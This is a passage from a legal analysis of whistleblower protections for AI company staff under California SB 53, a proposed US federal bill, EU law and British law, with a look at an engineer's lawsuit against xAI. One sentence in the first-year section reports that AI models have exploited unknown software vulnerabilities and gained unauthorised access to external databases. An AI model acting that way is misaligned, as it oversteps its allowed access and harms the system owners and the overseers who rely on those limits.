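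Concern about leaks might be another reason, since SB 53 requires state officials to consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing employees' reports to other parts of government. But a legislature worried mainly about leaks would probably have kept the trade-secret exception as well.

### When breaking a safety promise breaks the law

SB 53 may help AI company staff most through section 1102.5, the older law. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. Failing to comply with the framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that breaks a safety commitment in its framework can therefore violate a state statute, and section 1102.5 protects employees who report such violations.

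LawAI reaches the same conclusion, and the text of SB 53 supports it. Section 1107.1(j) preserves the right of employees who are not "covered employees" to report violations of SB 53 under the general law. These employees do not have to show that anyone might die, and they can report to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services.

This changes the invented case, which assumed that no law required the tests. If the evaluator works for a large frontier developer whose framework commits it to completing those tests before every release, cutting them short breaks California law. She can report it under section 1102.5, which gives her the benefit of the contributing-factor rule and does not require her to prove a substantial and specific danger. She can be mistaken about the violation as long as she had reasonable cause to believe it occurred.

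A large developer that shortens its tests can break the law in two other ways. It must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new frontier model, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework. If it says it tested the model as promised when it did not, the evaluator can report the false statement as well as the missing tests, although the company has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

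How much this helps depends on what the company promised. SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and reviews safeguards before a release. It does not specify which tests to run or how long they should last. Staff have much more to report if the company promised four weeks of testing by named methods than if it promised only "appropriate" testing. This gives companies a reason to be vague, as Sarbanes-Oxley does, but a company subject to SB 53 cannot choose to publish nothing.

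The company can also change its framework. It must publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so its staff may be comparing its conduct with an outdated public document for up to a month. An employee who reports a breach of the old version probably still has reasonable cause if they weren't told about the change. After publication, the same conduct may be lawful again. Only covered employees could then rely on the danger itself, and they would have to show that it meets the catastrophic-risk definition.

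Frameworks deal only with catastrophic risks, so this route does not cover most other lapses. An employee who thinks a chatbot is harming vulnerable users, for example, would need to find another law the company had broken.

### The first year

The law's first year is ending without official figures on how many employees have used it. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce annual reports with anonymised, combined information about covered employees' disclosures. The disclosures are exempt from the state's public records law. Lawsuits such as *Kim v. xAI* are public, but they provide no information about employees who reported a problem and kept their jobs.

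Employees have had plenty to report since SB 53 passed. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, note that AI models have since exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. California's approach inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois before anyone outside the state government could know whether employees were using its whistleblower provisions.

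The official reports will count disclosures from covered employees under SB 53 that the Attorney General has reviewed. They need not include reports made through a company's anonymous channel or under section 1102.5, which is the only route for employees without safety duties. A low number could mean that companies were fixing problems internally, that few employees qualified, or that those who qualified were afraid to report. The reports also need not include how many employees kept their jobs after reporting.

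## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees nationwide, whether or not they have safety duties, and would cover reports of some dangers that involve no violation of law. California's protections apply only in that state, and most AI company staff there can use them only to report a violation. Senator Chuck Grassley and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025 as S. 1792. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, in the House. LawAI traces the idea partly to a 2024 open letter in which OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

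### Who can report what, and to whom

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of the following:

- an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology
- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI
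- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

Security lapses are the easiest concerns to report under the bill. An engineer who finds that outsiders could copy a model's weights does not have to identify a law or estimate the harm. Under SB 53, the engineer would have to connect the lapse to a possible catastrophe.

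The bill sets no threshold for an employer's revenue or computing power. It applies to anyone in commerce who pays for the whistleblower's work, so it doesn't protect unpaid outside testers. Gitau and colleagues would also protect anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also cover reports of violations of state AI laws, since a researcher who reports a breach of SB 53 has no claim under the current bill.

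The bill would protect an employee who reports to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or Congress. The evaluator's report to her head of safety would therefore qualify, but a report to a journalist would not. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting employees who go public when official channels have failed, when those channels would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They call direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in US law, but Robert MacLean, the air marshal, made his disclosure to a television reporter and won under the whistleblower act for government employees.

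The remedies are reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The company pays no separate fine. Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, which would be at most $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. SB 53's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000.

No contract can waive an employee's rights under the bill, and an employer cannot force a claim into private arbitration first. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that this helps only people who have already come forward. Gitau and colleagues also propose a ban on imposing confidentiality agreements that could discourage a protected report, following a Securities and Exchange Commission rule.

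### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers a report of a substantial and specific danger, while the AI bill covers a report that someone failed to respond appropriately to such a danger. Gitau and colleagues analyzed the bill for two non-profits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. They argue that under the bill's wording, an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, which no comparable statute requires. They also warn that an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as appropriate.

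The first objection is somewhat overstated. The bill protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so she does not have to prove that the response was inadequate. Luskin goes too far the other way in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, saying that employees need only act in good faith. An honest but unreasonable belief would not qualify.

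Still, the employee must reasonably believe both that a danger exists and that the company hasn't responded to it adequately. The company can make the second belief harder to justify by telling her that a working group is reviewing her concern, because she then has to explain why that isn't enough. A response the company kept from her should matter less, provided courts judge her belief on the facts she knew, as they do under the Whistleblower Protection Act.

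The wording causes more trouble for an employee who gives the first warning. Suppose the evaluator discovers that a model can help someone make a weapon and tells her manager the same day. At that point, the company has not failed to respond to anything. A court that reads the wording broadly might treat her warning as information "regarding" a possible failure, but one that reads it literally could protect her only if she waited, saw the company do nothing and complained again.

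| What the evaluator reports | If the law protected reports of danger alone | Under the bill's wording |
|---|---|---|
| The company shortened the tests, but nothing yet suggests a particular danger | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Completed tests show that the model can help make a weapon, and nobody else knows yet | Strong case | Doubtful, because the company has had no chance to respond |
| The company knows those results and is about to release the model unchanged | Strong case | Strong case |
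| The company has added a filter that she thinks is too weak | Strong case if the danger remains | Depends on whether her view of the filter is reasonable |

The word "appropriately" in the bill could also reopen a question that has already been settled in government employees' favour. In Chambers's case, the Federal Circuit held that a warning of danger can qualify for protection even if it criticises a policy that reasonable people might defend. An AI company could argue that the bill makes the merits of its policy relevant again, because whether a response was appropriate is a matter of judgment.

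A whistleblower can therefore lose because of the Act's wording on coverage, even though her burden of proving causation is light. Suppose the company admits in its dismissal letter that it fired the evaluator for her warning. That proves causation, but she still loses if the court finds that she had no reasonable ground to call the company's response inadequate, and the company never has to prove its same-action defence.

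Something similar happened under Sarbanes-Oxley, which gave employees the contributing-factor rule from the start. Gitau and colleagues report that Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress had to amend the statute in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

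On balance, the phrase should be deleted. Gitau and colleagues see no clear benefit in it, though one argument for keeping it is that evaluators report dangers as part of their job. If every alarming test result counted as a protected report, an evaluator might always have a recent one to cite when the company disciplined her. Requiring a failure to respond separates a complaint about the company from ordinary work. But the same-action defence already deals with employees whom the company would have disciplined anyway, and it does so without removing protection from the first person to notice a hazard.

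Deleting it would not solve the evaluator's original problem, because she would still have to connect the shortened tests to a specific danger. Luskin's proposal would help her more, because it would protect employees who report that a company has ignored its own internal safety and security protocols. Luskin gives OpenAI's rushed testing of its GPT-4 Omni model as an example. The evaluator would then need only the company's testing policy and evidence that the company broke it. As with SB 53's published frameworks, companies might respond by writing vaguer policies, though they also need clear ones to run their tests.

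### The defence-bill amendment and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page *S. 1792* still listed the Senate bill's May 2025 referral to committee as the latest step. Only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored the bill. Also in June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation.

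Sayidali and colleagues think the amendment gives the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also say it extends protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers independent contractors. The amendment will become law only if Congress keeps it in the final defence bill.

A weaker version appeared in the Great American AI Act, a broad draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Its whistleblower section protects reports of violations of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), an analysis by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, also describes protection only for reports of legal violations. The remedies are the same as in Grassley's bill. Neither account mentions protection for reports of dangers that break no law, which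 Obernolte's own 2025 House bill would cover.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents the draft as making leading state whistleblower laws the national standard. That description is hard to accept because New York and California both protect at least some warnings about dangers that break no law. The draft would also override state laws that specifically target AI model development for three years. A company could argue that this includes SB 53's protection for warnings of catastrophic risk.

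The draft would still help some employees, because it requires large frontier developers to comply with a published safety framework. Violating that framework would break federal law, so an employee could report the violation without proving any danger. SB 53 gives employees the same option through California's general whistleblower law.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted in June that nobody had formally introduced the draft. In July, the draft's sponsors introduced a narrower bill developed from it, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). None of the bill's nine sections covers whistleblowers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The bill keeps the draft's duty to comply with a published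 framework, and its limits on state law are aimed at statutes such as SB 53.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act alone, staff in California could still report violations of their company's framework under the state's general law, which covers violations of federal statutes. Staff elsewhere would depend on their own state's law. Grassley's bill would protect them too, because it covers violations of federal law wherever the employee works. Together, the two bills would protect more reports than either would alone. If both passed, an evaluator whose company had promised to complete its tests would not have to rely on the "failure to appropriately respond" clause.

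In late August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee to take it up in September. As of August, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

### What employers object to

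Employers' main objection is that the bill covers too much. In June 2025 guidance on S. 1792, Fisher Phillips warned companies to expect complaints about biased algorithms, safeguards someone considers insufficient, and "other subjective concerns". It suggested that industry groups comment on the bill's scope, since the bill could apply to every employer that uses AI tools as well as to developers.

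The bill is broad, but less so than the firm suggests. A biased algorithm counts only if it breaks federal law or poses a substantial and specific danger. Courts have applied that phrase strictly, rejecting Chambers's prediction that understaffing would "almost surely" cause a death. The employers' complaint is stronger against the word "appropriately", which the bill does not define. Removing the "failure to respond" wording would make the law more predictable for companies and their staff.

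If the bill covered only developers, it would leave out, for example, employees of a hospital that uses an unsafe diagnostic tool. Those employees may see the harm before the developer does.

Discipline is another concern. Fisher Phillips advises that a good defence includes a thorough process showing that any punishment was "fair, consistent, and justified". A company that keeps records of such a process can still dismiss a whistleblower for misconduct. The rule disadvantages a company that had a good reason but cannot prove it to the high standard of the same-action defence. Congress accepted that disadvantage in its other whistleblower statutes.

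Employers could also argue, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce did in *Nassar*, that they would face pressure to settle meritless claims. Double back pay would increase that pressure. The bill's main safeguards against such claims are the reasonable-belief requirement and the Labor Department's initial screening of complaints. The number of complaints under existing statutes does not suggest that the bill would lead to a very large number, although it would cover many more employers than most of those statutes do.

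Companies have better grounds for concern about trade secrets. The bill has no trade-secret exception, and Fisher Phillips tells employers they may need to rewrite their confidentiality agreements. An employee could send a member of Congress test results that explain how a model helps to make a weapon. The bill limits this risk by protecting only "lawful" acts and naming no recipient outside the company except public authorities, but it sets no rules for how those authorities handle what they receive. Congress could fix that without weakening anyone's protection by copying SB 53's rule on sharing reports within government.

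### The burden of proof in court and a 90-day presumption

For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill adopts the procedure of the aviation statute, AIR21, "including the legal burdens of proof". If the department takes more than 180 days to decide, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill's rules for those lawsuits cover juries and time limits but don't specify the burden of proof, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies the AIR21 burdens in court.

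The omission could matter a great deal. The bill forbids punishing someone "because of" a report, and under *Nassar* that phrase would normally require but-for cause. A company could argue that Congress gave employees a lighter burden of proof before the Labor Department but kept the ordinary one for jury trials. The employee would reply that Congress cannot have meant to make her case harder to prove because the department was slow.

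The employee's argument is more sensible, but the company's has support in the bill's text. If the company's argument prevailed, an evaluator who had a 60 per cent chance of being fired anyway would win before the department but lose before a jury. Gitau and colleagues do not mention this gap. Congress could close it by adding one sentence that applies the aviation burdens of proof to lawsuits.

The existing disagreement over whether knowledge and timing are enough to prove a contributing factor would also apply to the bill. Gitau and colleagues propose adding the 90-day presumption from California's SB 497. With that presumption, a court could no longer reject the evaluator's evidence of causation at the outset merely because she had sent the file in the meantime.

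As in California, how much more the presumption would help the employee depends on what the company must do to rebut it, and the proposed wording doesn't specify that. The amendment should require clear and convincing evidence that the company would have fired her anyway, both in court and before the Labor Department.

A smaller flaw in the proposed text is that it applies to "any action prohibited under subsection (a)", and that subsection prohibits an action only if the employer took it because of a report. Read literally, the text would require the employee to prove retaliation before the law would presume it. A court would probably read the words as covering any firing, demotion or similar harm, but Congress could state this explicitly.

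Even a well-drafted presumption would apply only after the employee had shown that the law protected her report. Gitau and colleagues regard the presumption as a step towards the best practice abroad, where the burden shifts to the employer without the employee having to offer any evidence that the report contributed to the punishment.

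## Reversed burdens in the European Union and Britain

The main foreign example of a reversed burden is the EU Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Article 21(5) presumes retaliation once an employee establishes that they made a report and suffered a detriment, unless the employer proves that it acted on duly justified grounds. British law also puts much of the burden on employers, but it uses different tests for dismissals and lesser harms.

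The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, while British law also protects people who warn that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

### Article 21(5) and the contributing-factor rule

The European Union justified the presumption in recital 93 of the Directive on the grounds that retaliation is hard to prove and that employers have more power and resources to document their reasons. Senator Levin made much the same argument in 1989, but the US Congress chose a different rule.

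| Step | Contributing-factor rule | Article 21(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The employee proves that she made a protected report | The same |
| Knowledge | The employee proves that the employer knew or suspected | The employee need not prove it |
| Harm | The employee proves an adverse action | The employee proves a detriment |
| Link | The employee proves that the report played some part | The court presumes it |
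| Employer's answer | It would have done the same without the report | It had duly justified grounds |
| Employer's level of proof | Clear and convincing evidence | Not stated, so national law decides |

The presumption helps most when evidence is missing. An employee who reported anonymously, for example, does not have to prove that her managers worked out who she was, which was a serious difficulty for Lawson in California. The company would have to show that they did not know, or that it had another good reason for its action. When both sides have plenty of evidence, the presumption may decide only exact ties, which the U.S. Supreme Court in *Schaffer* considered very rare.

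The European rule can be weaker than the American one because it does not set a standard of proof. If a national court required proof only on the balance of probabilities, a company that was 60 per cent likely to have fired the evaluator anyway could win, but it would lose under the American contributing-factor rule.

The Whistleblowing International Network's *Implementing the EU Directive on Whistleblowing* urges governments to close this gap by requiring employers to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that they would have taken the same action for independent, legitimate reasons without the report. This would combine the European presumption with the American same-action defence. But it is less generous to whistleblowers than recital 93, which allows no link between the report and the employer's action. Under the network's proposal, the evaluator would lose if the company was 95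 per cent likely to have fired her for the file alone.

A recital can guide how a court reads an article but cannot replace it, and other parts of the Directive are less favourable to employees. Article 5 defines retaliation as conduct "prompted by" a report, and recital 44 preserves an employer's freedom to make decisions that a report did not prompt. Neither addresses a decision that a manager made partly because of a report and partly for another reason.

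National laws may settle the point differently. In Germany, according to DLA Piper, the employer can prove either that it had sufficiently justified reasons or that the report was not the basis for its action. This would help the evaluator's employer, which could rely on the file without having to deny that the report influenced its decision.

The Directive might still stop the company from using the file against her, depending on where she sent it. Employees who give a regulator confidential material do not break their duty of confidentiality if they reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. They may also copy documents or look at files outside their normal work, as long as they commit no separate crime in getting them. If the evaluator had sent the file to a regulator, the company would struggle to justify firing her for it. But she sent it to an outside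 tester, which is neither an internal channel nor a public authority.

The Directive also protects public disclosure if the authorities fail to take appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

### When the Directive began to cover AI

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). Under *Article 113* of the Act, this protection began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on developers of general-purpose models. During that year, the European Commission held that protection did not automatically extend to such reports, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing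 Channel Announced* (2025) instead treated the Act as a product safety law and therefore as already within the Directive's scope.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package left article 87 and its starting date unchanged but postponed the main rules on high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. An employee cannot report a company for breaking a duty that does not yet apply, so the delay narrows what staff working on those systems can report. The package did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which matter more to frontier AI staff.

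Employees still depend on national law for most of the Directive's protection. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) reported in April that all 27 member states had passed whistleblower laws but none fully complied with the Directive. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide for AI whistleblowers, warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to their laws. An employee in such a country would probably have to argue that article 87 of the Act protects her anyway.

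### Which safety lapses are breaches

The AI Act outlaws some safety lapses that an American employee could report only as dangers. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons-related incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among these risks. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* lists risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity among these providers' duties.

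Several lapses at a frontier developer therefore appear to qualify. Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity as an example of a breach, so an engineer could report that outsiders can easily steal a model's weights. An employee could also report that the company had hidden a serious incident that the Act required it to disclose, or had released a model without addressing a systemic risk it had found in testing.

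The evaluator's complaint about shortened tests is less certain to involve a breach, because the company may have assessed the risk adequately in other ways. But she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach. The Directive also treats conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without formally breaking it as a breach, which might include an assessment too brief to find anything. She can report before the release, because the Directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur". Unlike the US federal Act, the Directive would not require her to show a substantial and specific danger.

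Other warnings remain outside the Directive. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still exempts models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research. A company could invoke that exemption for an experimental model, though not for one it also sells. If a company has assessed and managed a risk as the Act requires, an employee who still thinks the risk is unacceptable has no breach to report.

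### The AI Office's reporting channel

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a provider can stay anonymous while submitting documents in any EU language and answering follow-up questions. According to eucrim, the AI Office should acknowledge a report within seven working days and say within fourteen whether it can handle the matter. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advised on the channel's policies, says that three dedicated staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties.

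People who report to an EU body, such as the AI Office, qualify for protection under the same conditions as those who report to a national authority. The AI Office has also been able to enforce the rules since August 2026.

Staff in California can use the AI Office's channel, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative warns that they get no EU protection against retaliation unless EU law governs their contract. SB 53 would not protect the report either, because the AI Office is not among its listed recipients. Anonymity is therefore the main protection the channel offers most employees of the leading American companies.

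### Warnings of danger under British law

British whistleblower law is part of the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended in 1998. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm. Irwin Mitchell's *Can an employee allege their dismissal is a detriment for whistleblowing?* lists these kinds, which include a breach of any legal obligation and a danger to any individual's health and safety.

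That wording covers more AI risks than SB 53 does because it does not require a breach of the law, a minimum number of deaths or a particular way for the harm to occur. An employee in London could report that a chatbot was endangering a single vulnerable user. The evaluator would still have to explain how shortened tests put someone in danger, but a test result showing that the model could help make a weapon should be enough.

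If the company then punishes her, the test depends on whether it dismissed her or did something less severe.

### Dismissal and the "principal reason"

A dismissal is automatically unfair if the principal reason for it was a protected disclosure (Reed Smith, 2011). The leading case on who must prove that reason is *Kuzel v Roche* (2008). Dr Kuzel said Roche had dismissed her for whistleblowing, and Roche gave a different reason. The tribunal accepted neither explanation and attributed the dismissal to a manager's loss of temper, according to Thompsons' *Kuzel v Roche*.

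The Court of Appeal held that the burden of proving the reason for a dismissal stays with the employer even when the employee alleges that the reason was whistleblowing. The employee must produce some evidence for that explanation but does not have to prove it. Lord Justice Mummery, giving the judgment, reasoned that the employer knows its reason for dismissing someone and so "must prove what it was."

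Kuzel nevertheless lost the whistleblowing part of her claim. Brightmine's *Whistleblowing* explains that a tribunal that rejects the employer's reason does not have to accept the employee's, and can find that the employer has at least disproved whistleblowing. Kuzel's dismissal was unfair but not automatically unfair, which mattered because the law capped compensation for ordinary unfair dismissal but not for whistleblowing, as Litigation Letter's *Dismissal of whistle blower* noted about the earlier appeal in her case.

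Kuzel could bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim alongside her whistleblowing claim. An employee who has not worked long enough to bring the ordinary claim would probably have to prove that whistleblowing was the reason for the dismissal, which is a disadvantage in an industry where people often change jobs. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for a shorter qualifying period and the removal of the cap on compensation.

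When an employer had mixed motives, the principal-reason test can be harder for the employee to satisfy than but-for cause. Suppose the evaluator's manager dismissed her mainly because of the file but would have given her only a warning if she had never criticised the tests. Her criticism was a but-for cause, so she could win under *Nassar*. In Britain the company could defeat her whistleblowing claim by proving that the file was the principal reason, although she might still win an ordinary unfair dismissal claim.

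### Lesser harms and "material influence"

The law protects the evaluator much more if the company demotes her or denies her a promotion. In *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that an employer is liable if the disclosure materially influenced its treatment of the worker. *Causation in whistleblowing cases* (Gore, 2011) explains that this means any more than trivial influence. The employer must prove that the disclosure had no such influence.

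The British employer has to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, as HSF Kramer's *whistleblowing detriment claims made easier for employees* (2011) reported of the earlier ruling in the case. That is a lower standard than clear and convincing evidence, but the fact itself is harder to prove. An American employer can admit that the report played a part and still win with a same-action defence, whereas a British employer that admits a material influence loses on causation, even if there was a 95 per cent chance that it would have demoted the evaluator for the file alone.

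An employer can still escape liability under this test if it was responding to the conflict that followed a report and not to the report itself. In *Fecitt*, nurses reported a colleague's false statements, and relations at their walk-in centre then broke down. The appeal tribunal found for the nurses over their employer's attempt to deal with the breakdown, but the Court of Appeal reversed that result. In *Marano*, by contrast, the agency had to prove its same-action defence because the agent's report had set off the events that led to his transfer. An AI company that moved the evaluator off launch reviews to end an argument might do better under British law than under the American rule.

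Who made the decision also matters. Stevens & Bolton's *whistleblowing detriment claims* explains that in a claim over a harm short of dismissal, a tribunal cannot attribute one person's knowledge and motive to a decision-maker who did not know about the disclosure. In dismissal cases it sometimes can, because the UK Supreme Court held in *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019) that a tribunal can look behind an invented reason when a superior has used it to hide the real one. A later judgment published by The National Archives distinguishes that ruling from cases about lesser harms. The evaluator may therefore have a weaker claim if a manager secretly engineers her demotion rather than her dismissal.

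In *Rice v Wicked Vision*, the parties disputed whether a dismissed whistleblower can also use the lighter test by treating the dismissal as a detriment. In *Appellants Case Rice v Wicked Vision Ltd*, the employers argue that the Act allows such employees to claim only for unfair dismissal, while the employees argue that they can also claim for detriment. If the employees are right, the evaluator might not have to show that her report was the principal reason for her dismissal, since a more than trivial influence could be enough. On the employers' reading, she would have a stronger claim if the company had demoted her than if it had fired her.

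## Dismissals at xAI and OpenAI tested under each rule

Two disputes that became public in 2026 show how the rules might apply to real dismissals. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, is suing over his dismissal, which he says followed warnings about the company's chatbot, Grok. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who say they were doing their jobs. No court is known to have made findings about either dispute, and the employees have said far more in public than the companies.

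### Kim's lawsuit

Kim joined xAI in 2024 and, by his account, rose to a leadership position within months. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted Musk's instructions and rejected the safety measures Kim wanted. The complaint says Ba abruptly fired Kim in September 2025, when Kim was about to give a presentation on AI safety to the company's leaders. A law firm's summary, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, says the presentation was only days away.

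Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County Superior Court in June 2026. He claims retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law and seeks unspecified damages. He says he raised the risks of discrimination, misinformation and help with dangerous weapons, according to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026).

The companies' side is almost entirely missing. Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to reporters' questions about the lawsuit. In October, after missing an earlier hearing and receiving a subpoena, SpaceX sent a witness to a New York City Council hearing on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that Kim testified there that his boss had dismissed AI safety as useless because AI would "kill us all anyway".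 The SpaceX witness, a government relations manager, said she did not know about the firing. The Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters she believed the witness was lying.

Press coverage up to the hearing mentions neither a company explanation for the dismissal nor a ruling in the case, which appears to be at an early stage.

### Which of Kim's warnings the law covers

The two measures written for people like Kim do not help him. SB 53's whistleblower provisions took effect more than three months after xAI fired him, and the federal bill is not law. He therefore has to rely mainly on section 1102.5, which requires a violation of the law. His complaint seems drafted to meet that requirement, alleging that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction.

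xAI could answer that section 1102.5 protects people who disclose a violation, whereas Kim only predicted one. It could also ask which law he had in mind. The federal ban on biological weapons applies to people who act knowingly, and a company whose chatbot answers a stranger's question may not have done so. Kim needs only reasonable cause for his belief, so he could be wrong about this and still have protection. But his warning about discrimination may give him a firmer legal footing than his warning about weapons, because businesses already have many duties not to discriminate.

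Two other parts of section 1102.5 could help Kim. One protects employees who refuse to take part in unlawful activity. Kang reports that Kim says the company pressured him to bypass safety features. If he refused, and if bypassing them would have been unlawful, his refusal is protected. The other part forbids an employer to retaliate because it believes an employee *may* disclose a violation. Kim's claim therefore doesn't fail merely because he never gave the presentation, provided Ba expected it to reveal something unlawful and not just reckless.

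If xAI had fired Kim a year later, SB 53 would have been in force, and he would have had to show that his duties made him a covered employee. He says he built systems for training Grok, and xAI could argue that this was engineering work and that other employees were responsible for safety. His warning about biological weapons could meet the definition of a catastrophic risk if he had evidence that Grok gave expert-level help and that many people might die. A warning about a chatbot that explains how to make conventional explosives would fit less easily, because SB 53's list of weapons omits them.

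Kim's account fits the federal bill better. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that he complained to his supervisors repeatedly. If Ba rejected the safety measures each time, Kim has evidence of the failure to respond that the bill requires. He would still have to show that the danger was substantial and specific.

### What Kim and xAI would each have to prove

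Under the contributing-factor rule, which governs the section 1102.5 claim, Kim must prove that retaliation played some part in the firing. He should have little trouble showing that Ba knew about the complaints if Ba received them himself. The timing is more complicated than in the invented case because Kim complained repeatedly. xAI could say that it had tolerated his complaints for months and must have fired him for something else. Kim could reply that the presentation changed the situation, since it would have taken his criticism past Ba to leaders who might have agreed with it.

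His claim that Musk wanted safety testing fits this explanation, because Ba would then have had a personal reason to stop the presentation. xAI could also use the claim to argue that a company whose owner wanted more testing had no motive to punish someone for asking for it. That argument is weak if Ba made the decision, since the law attributes his motive to the company.

A same-action defence would require xAI to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired Kim that September even if he had never raised safety concerns. The best evidence would be records made before anyone scheduled the presentation, such as poor reviews, warnings, or a plan to abolish his post. Evidence that xAI had fired other managers for similar failings would also help. Kim's early promotion makes a performance explanation only slightly harder to prove, because he could have done well in 2024 and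 badly in 2025. If the explanation rested on Ba's word alone, xAI would have the same problem as PPG in *Lawson*, where the supervisor who wanted the dismissal was also the main witness that it was legitimate.

xAI would have a much lighter burden under the pretext test, because Kim would have to persuade the jury that the company's stated reason concealed retaliation. Ba's alleged remark would help Kim, since it suggests contempt for AI safety, the subject of the complaints. But contempt for AI safety is not quite the same as a wish to punish someone for raising it, and xAI might dispute that Ba made the remark.

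Until xAI gives a reason for firing Kim, nobody outside the company can judge how hard it would be for Kim to disprove it. xAI's silence in the press is not evidence of pretext. Employers often say nothing about former staff, especially during a lawsuit, and the SpaceX witness offered no explanation that could contradict an earlier one. In court, the effect of silence would depend on the rule. Under a reversed burden, Kim would have to establish only a covered report and the firing, and xAI would lose unless it proved duly justified grounds.

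Kim's other claim, for wrongful discharge, probably requires the stronger proof of causation that Lawson had to give on a similar claim. A jury could therefore find that retaliation contributed to Kim's dismissal but was too minor a reason to support this claim.

### The OpenAI dismissals

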